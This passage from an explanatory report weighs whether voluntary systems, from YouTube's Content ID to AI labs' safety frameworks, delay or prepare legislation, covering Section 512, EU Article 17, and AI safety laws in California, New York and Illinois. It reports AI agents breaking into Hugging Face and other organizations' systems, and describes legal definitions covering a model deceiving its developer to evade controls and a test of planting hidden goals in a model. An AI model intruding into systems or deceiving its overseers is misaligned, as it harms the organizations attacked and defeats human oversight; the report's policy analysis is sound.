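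Even a small reduction in the risk of a biological weapon could be worth a great deal. But extra time helps only if someone uses it to improve defenses, and a few months is much too short to develop and stockpile most vaccines. Researchers cannot safely let volunteers try to make a pathogen, so they would have to use harmless substitutes and learn less about the real danger.

Accidents are easier to measure. An outside team could plant staged violations in a lab's test records and count how many the lab finds and how long it takes. If the team planted 100 and the lab found 90 within a day, the public would learn much more than it does from a report that the lab found nothing else serious. For loss of control, a similar test would be to train a model to pursue a hidden goal and have investigators who don't know the goal try to discover it. If they failed, the lab would have good reason to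 delay a release, but success would show only that they can find the kinds of goals researchers know how to plant.

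## Whether private systems delay law or prepare it

Labs' voluntary testing may affect whether lawmakers ever require tests like these. Critics think private systems reduce the pressure to legislate to nothing, because a company with a working program can tell lawmakers that it is already handling the problem. Supporters think these systems help lawmakers write good law by showing them which rules work before they make them compulsory. There are almost twenty years of evidence on this question from copyright and about three from AI.

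### Copyright in the United States

The text of Section 512, the copyright safe harbor, has changed little since Congress passed it in 1998, nine years before Content ID. *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (Homar, 2023) describes how much practice has changed since then. Rightsholders now use software to find copies and send notices, and platforms largely use software to decide how to handle them, although the statute requires neither. Many platforms also block uploads before anyone has complained.

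Congress had expected private practice to help shape the law. To keep the safe harbor, a site must accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools for identifying or protecting copyrighted works. Copyright owners and online services must develop these tools together in an open process, and anyone must be able to get them on reasonable terms. By 2020 no tool had qualified. Content ID couldn't, because YouTube built it alone and restricts who may use it. YouTube and the big rightsholders already had a system that suited them, so they had little reason to spend years negotiating one for everybody.

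In May 2020, after more than four years of study, the U.S. Copyright Office reported that the balance Congress intended in Section 512, the safe harbor for online platforms, was "askew". It thought courts had been too generous to platforms, for example on how much a site must know before it has to act and how firmly it must deal with repeat infringers. The Office advised Congress to adjust several provisions without rewriting the section, and wanted more study before any requirement to filter uploads. Congress has not made the changes. The biggest recent shift came from the Supreme Court, whose Cox ruling in March 2026 weakened the threat of liability that gives platforms a reason to seek the safe harbor.

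This history fits the claim that private systems delay law, but political deadlock explains it about as well. Rightsholders wanted stricter duties for platforms, platforms opposed those duties, and each side had enough influence in Congress to block the other. Rightsholders also kept asking for new laws after Content ID was introduced, and succeeded in Europe, which suggests that the system had not satisfied them.

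### What Europe copied and what it added

European rightsholders complained of a "value gap" between what platforms earned from their work and what platforms paid for it. Their lobbying led to Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes a large commercial platform itself liable when a user uploads infringing material, unless the platform has a license. To avoid liability without one, the platform must show that it tried to get a license, that it acts quickly on notices, and that it made "best efforts" to keep out works that rightsholders have identified to it. Article 17 never mentions filters, but Homar explains that the financial risk leaves platforms little choice but to use them.

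Much of this design comes from Content ID. The rightsholder supplies a reference file, and the platform checks uploads against it before anyone sees them. The European Commission's 2016 proposal gave "effective content recognition technologies" as an example of what platforms should use. YouTube had already shown that the technology could work at a very large scale, which made it easier to demand from other platforms. Article 17 also judges a platform's efforts by "high industry standards of professional diligence", so if YouTube improves its matching, its competitors may have to catch up to meet their legal duty.

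The EU also added things that YouTube had not offered:

- Any rightsholder who provides the necessary information can trigger the duty, whereas YouTube chooses who may use Content ID.
- Users have a right to quote, criticize, review and parody, and a platform's cooperation with rightsholders must not keep lawful uploads offline.
- Rightsholders must justify their requests, a person must review any decision to block or remove an upload that the user contests, and users can take the dispute to an outside body or a court.

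These additions would help Ana if a label blocked her album review. They would help less with an ordinary Content ID claim, because Article 17's complaint procedure covers blocked and removed uploads, and most Content ID claims only redirect a video's advertising revenue to the claimant.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty as a threat to free expression. The court upheld the duty in April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19). It accepted that large platforms would in practice have to filter automatically and that this restricts expression, and it found the restriction justified because of the safeguards around it. But it held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression. It also held that the law cannot require platforms to block material if recognizing it as unlawful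 would take an independent legal assessment.

That is a demanding condition, because no matching software can reliably recognize criticism or parody. A platform could still automatically block a complete copy of a film, but a person would have to decide about Ana's 25 seconds of music. Germany's 2021 law, for example, presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material and takes no more than 15 seconds of audio or video. Ana's clip is too long for this, but she could flag it as a lawful quotation, and the video would normally stay up while the platform considered the label's complaint. Content ID instead applies the label's instruction first.

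Content ID operated in both the United States and Europe, but only Europe legislated, so Content ID alone can't explain why the United States didn't. It did influence what the European law contained, though the law came almost twelve years later, and its protections for users came more from the political fight over Article 17 than from anything YouTube had tried.

### From safety frameworks to state law

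AI labs began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and California made them compulsory two years later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes close to endorsing the view that private systems prepare the way for law. Legislators found in the bill that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient to protect the public.

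SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the state keeps confidential.

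The developer decides what its framework promises, but must then follow it. A California Legislature analysis puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Suppose a lab's framework promises three weeks of biological testing, and the lab wants to release a model after one. Before SB 53, breaking the promise would have brought the lab some bad publicity. Now it risks a fine unless it first changes the framework. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public might learn of the change only after the release.

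New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The start date, frameworks, incident reports and first fine described below for New York's RAISE Act come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For Illinois's SB 315, the start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the reporting deadlines from Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

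| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life |
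| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit requirement goes furthest beyond what labs had been doing voluntarily. An independent third party must check each year whether the developer has complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. He told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

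Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models nationwide. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right way to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### How much California learned

This history also shows how a law can end up requiring little more than the companies already do. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

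The new bill dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators also removed a provision letting the attorney general write rules under the law. Instead, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. If the 10²⁶ threshold becomes outdated, legislators will have to pass another bill to change it.

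Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes some of the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. But the industry was divided. A California Assembly committee analysis listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, while several trade groups opposed the bill or wanted changes. Anthropic already published a framework, so the bill would require little change from it while binding competitors that did less. Voluntary practice can therefore help a law pass by giving some companies a reason to support it, though probably only if the law stays close to what those companies already do.

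The first big test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, exposed a gap in its reporting rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or a full-scale catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A serious break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

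The state might learn little even from a reportable incident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. OpenAI voluntarily went further by letting outside researchers read its agents' transcripts, and legislators could make such access compulsory.

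The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, makes the best case for SB 53 as a way to prepare better law. It assumes that a government that regulates AI too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. The study treats SB 53 as a critical first step and notes that it has already inspired New York and Illinois.

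But a year after the law passed, the study was still addressing basic choices, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This advice is useful for making the law work, but it is not yet evidence that the law has made labs behave more safely. The study's contributors had close ties to both the regulators and the AI companies. Since finishing their work on the study, one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

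### The bill one senator stopped

The best-known evidence for the claim that private systems delay law comes from Congress. On September 29, 2026, the day the White House accord was signed, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

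Warner asked for unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill did not yet have a number, and such requests usually fail for disputed bills, so the objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Roll Call reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. None of his reported reasons was that the accord had made a law unnecessary.

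House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to saying so after lunch at the White House with Trump and the technology executives. He pushed back on calls for regulation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He promised further deliberation but no bill. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for record stock market listings could be trusted to put safety ahead of their share price.

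However, the Senate's main effort had stalled before anyone signed the accord. Cruz was negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Disagreements over how far to go were already hindering the talks by September 11, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Early on September 29, hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election.

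Congress also had reasons for doing nothing that predated the accord. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus two weeks before the accord and that Trump still opposed regulation. That same day, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that industry leaders' own warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* adds that Congress struggles to pass even uncontroversial laws, and that divisions among Republicans had defeated an attempt to override state AI laws the year before.

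Congress had enacted none of the pending proposals by early December. Besides Warner's bill and the Cruz talks, these include Republican Senator Josh Hawley's plan to require testing before release. In October, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cruz had said that his committee could take up a bill only in the session after the election. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

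A federal law could also weaken existing rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set binding government standards, make independent audits mandatory, and let states go further. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and required only what the accord promises, developers might be freed from Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

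### Coincidence and cause

The accord and Warner's bill came on the same day partly because both responded to the same events. Models had broken into other organizations' systems that summer, and the public wanted action. Johnson's remarks show that a politician can use a voluntary promise as a reason to wait, but he and Trump would probably have resisted regulation even without the accord. It may still have mattered a little, because waiting is easier to defend when the companies have promised something. The Senate negotiators may also have known that the accord was coming, though the reports of their disagreements don't mention it.

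Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress were looking at the same companies and the same voluntary frameworks, but only the three states passed laws. Content ID was likewise the same system in Europe and America, and the legal results differed there too, so local politics probably mattered more than the private system. The comparison between the states and Congress is imperfect, because Congress's inaction was one of the reasons the states acted.

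Private systems have had a clearer effect on what laws contain than on when they pass. Article 17 requires the kind of matching YouTube had already built, and SB 53 requires the kind of framework leading labs had already published. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested taking the same approach at the federal level by finding out which "self-imposed regs" companies could operate within and possibly adding some form of certification. This would produce workable rules, but lawmakers who start with what companies find comfortable may never address the risks companies prefer to ignore.

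Events in 2027 could provide better evidence. Suppose senators who supported compulsory testing in September drop it and cite the accord, but support AI laws on subjects it doesn't cover, such as children's use of chatbots, as strongly as before. That would be good evidence that the accord delayed legislation. If Congress instead studies the first audits under the accord and then requires better ones, with penalties, the accord will have helped prepare the law. California could provide similar evidence sooner, if its legislature widened the definition of a reportable incident because of the Hugging Face attack.

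A disaster would make the timing of a law much harder to interpret, because Congress would probably respond to one whatever the labs had promised. Schatz said that a catastrophe before the election should bring the Senate back to Washington. The law's contents would still be informative. The private systems and the state laws would have done some useful preparation if legislators could draw on audit methods and reporting rules that people had already tried, but the years of voluntary commitments would have helped little if legislators had to invent everything in a few weeks.
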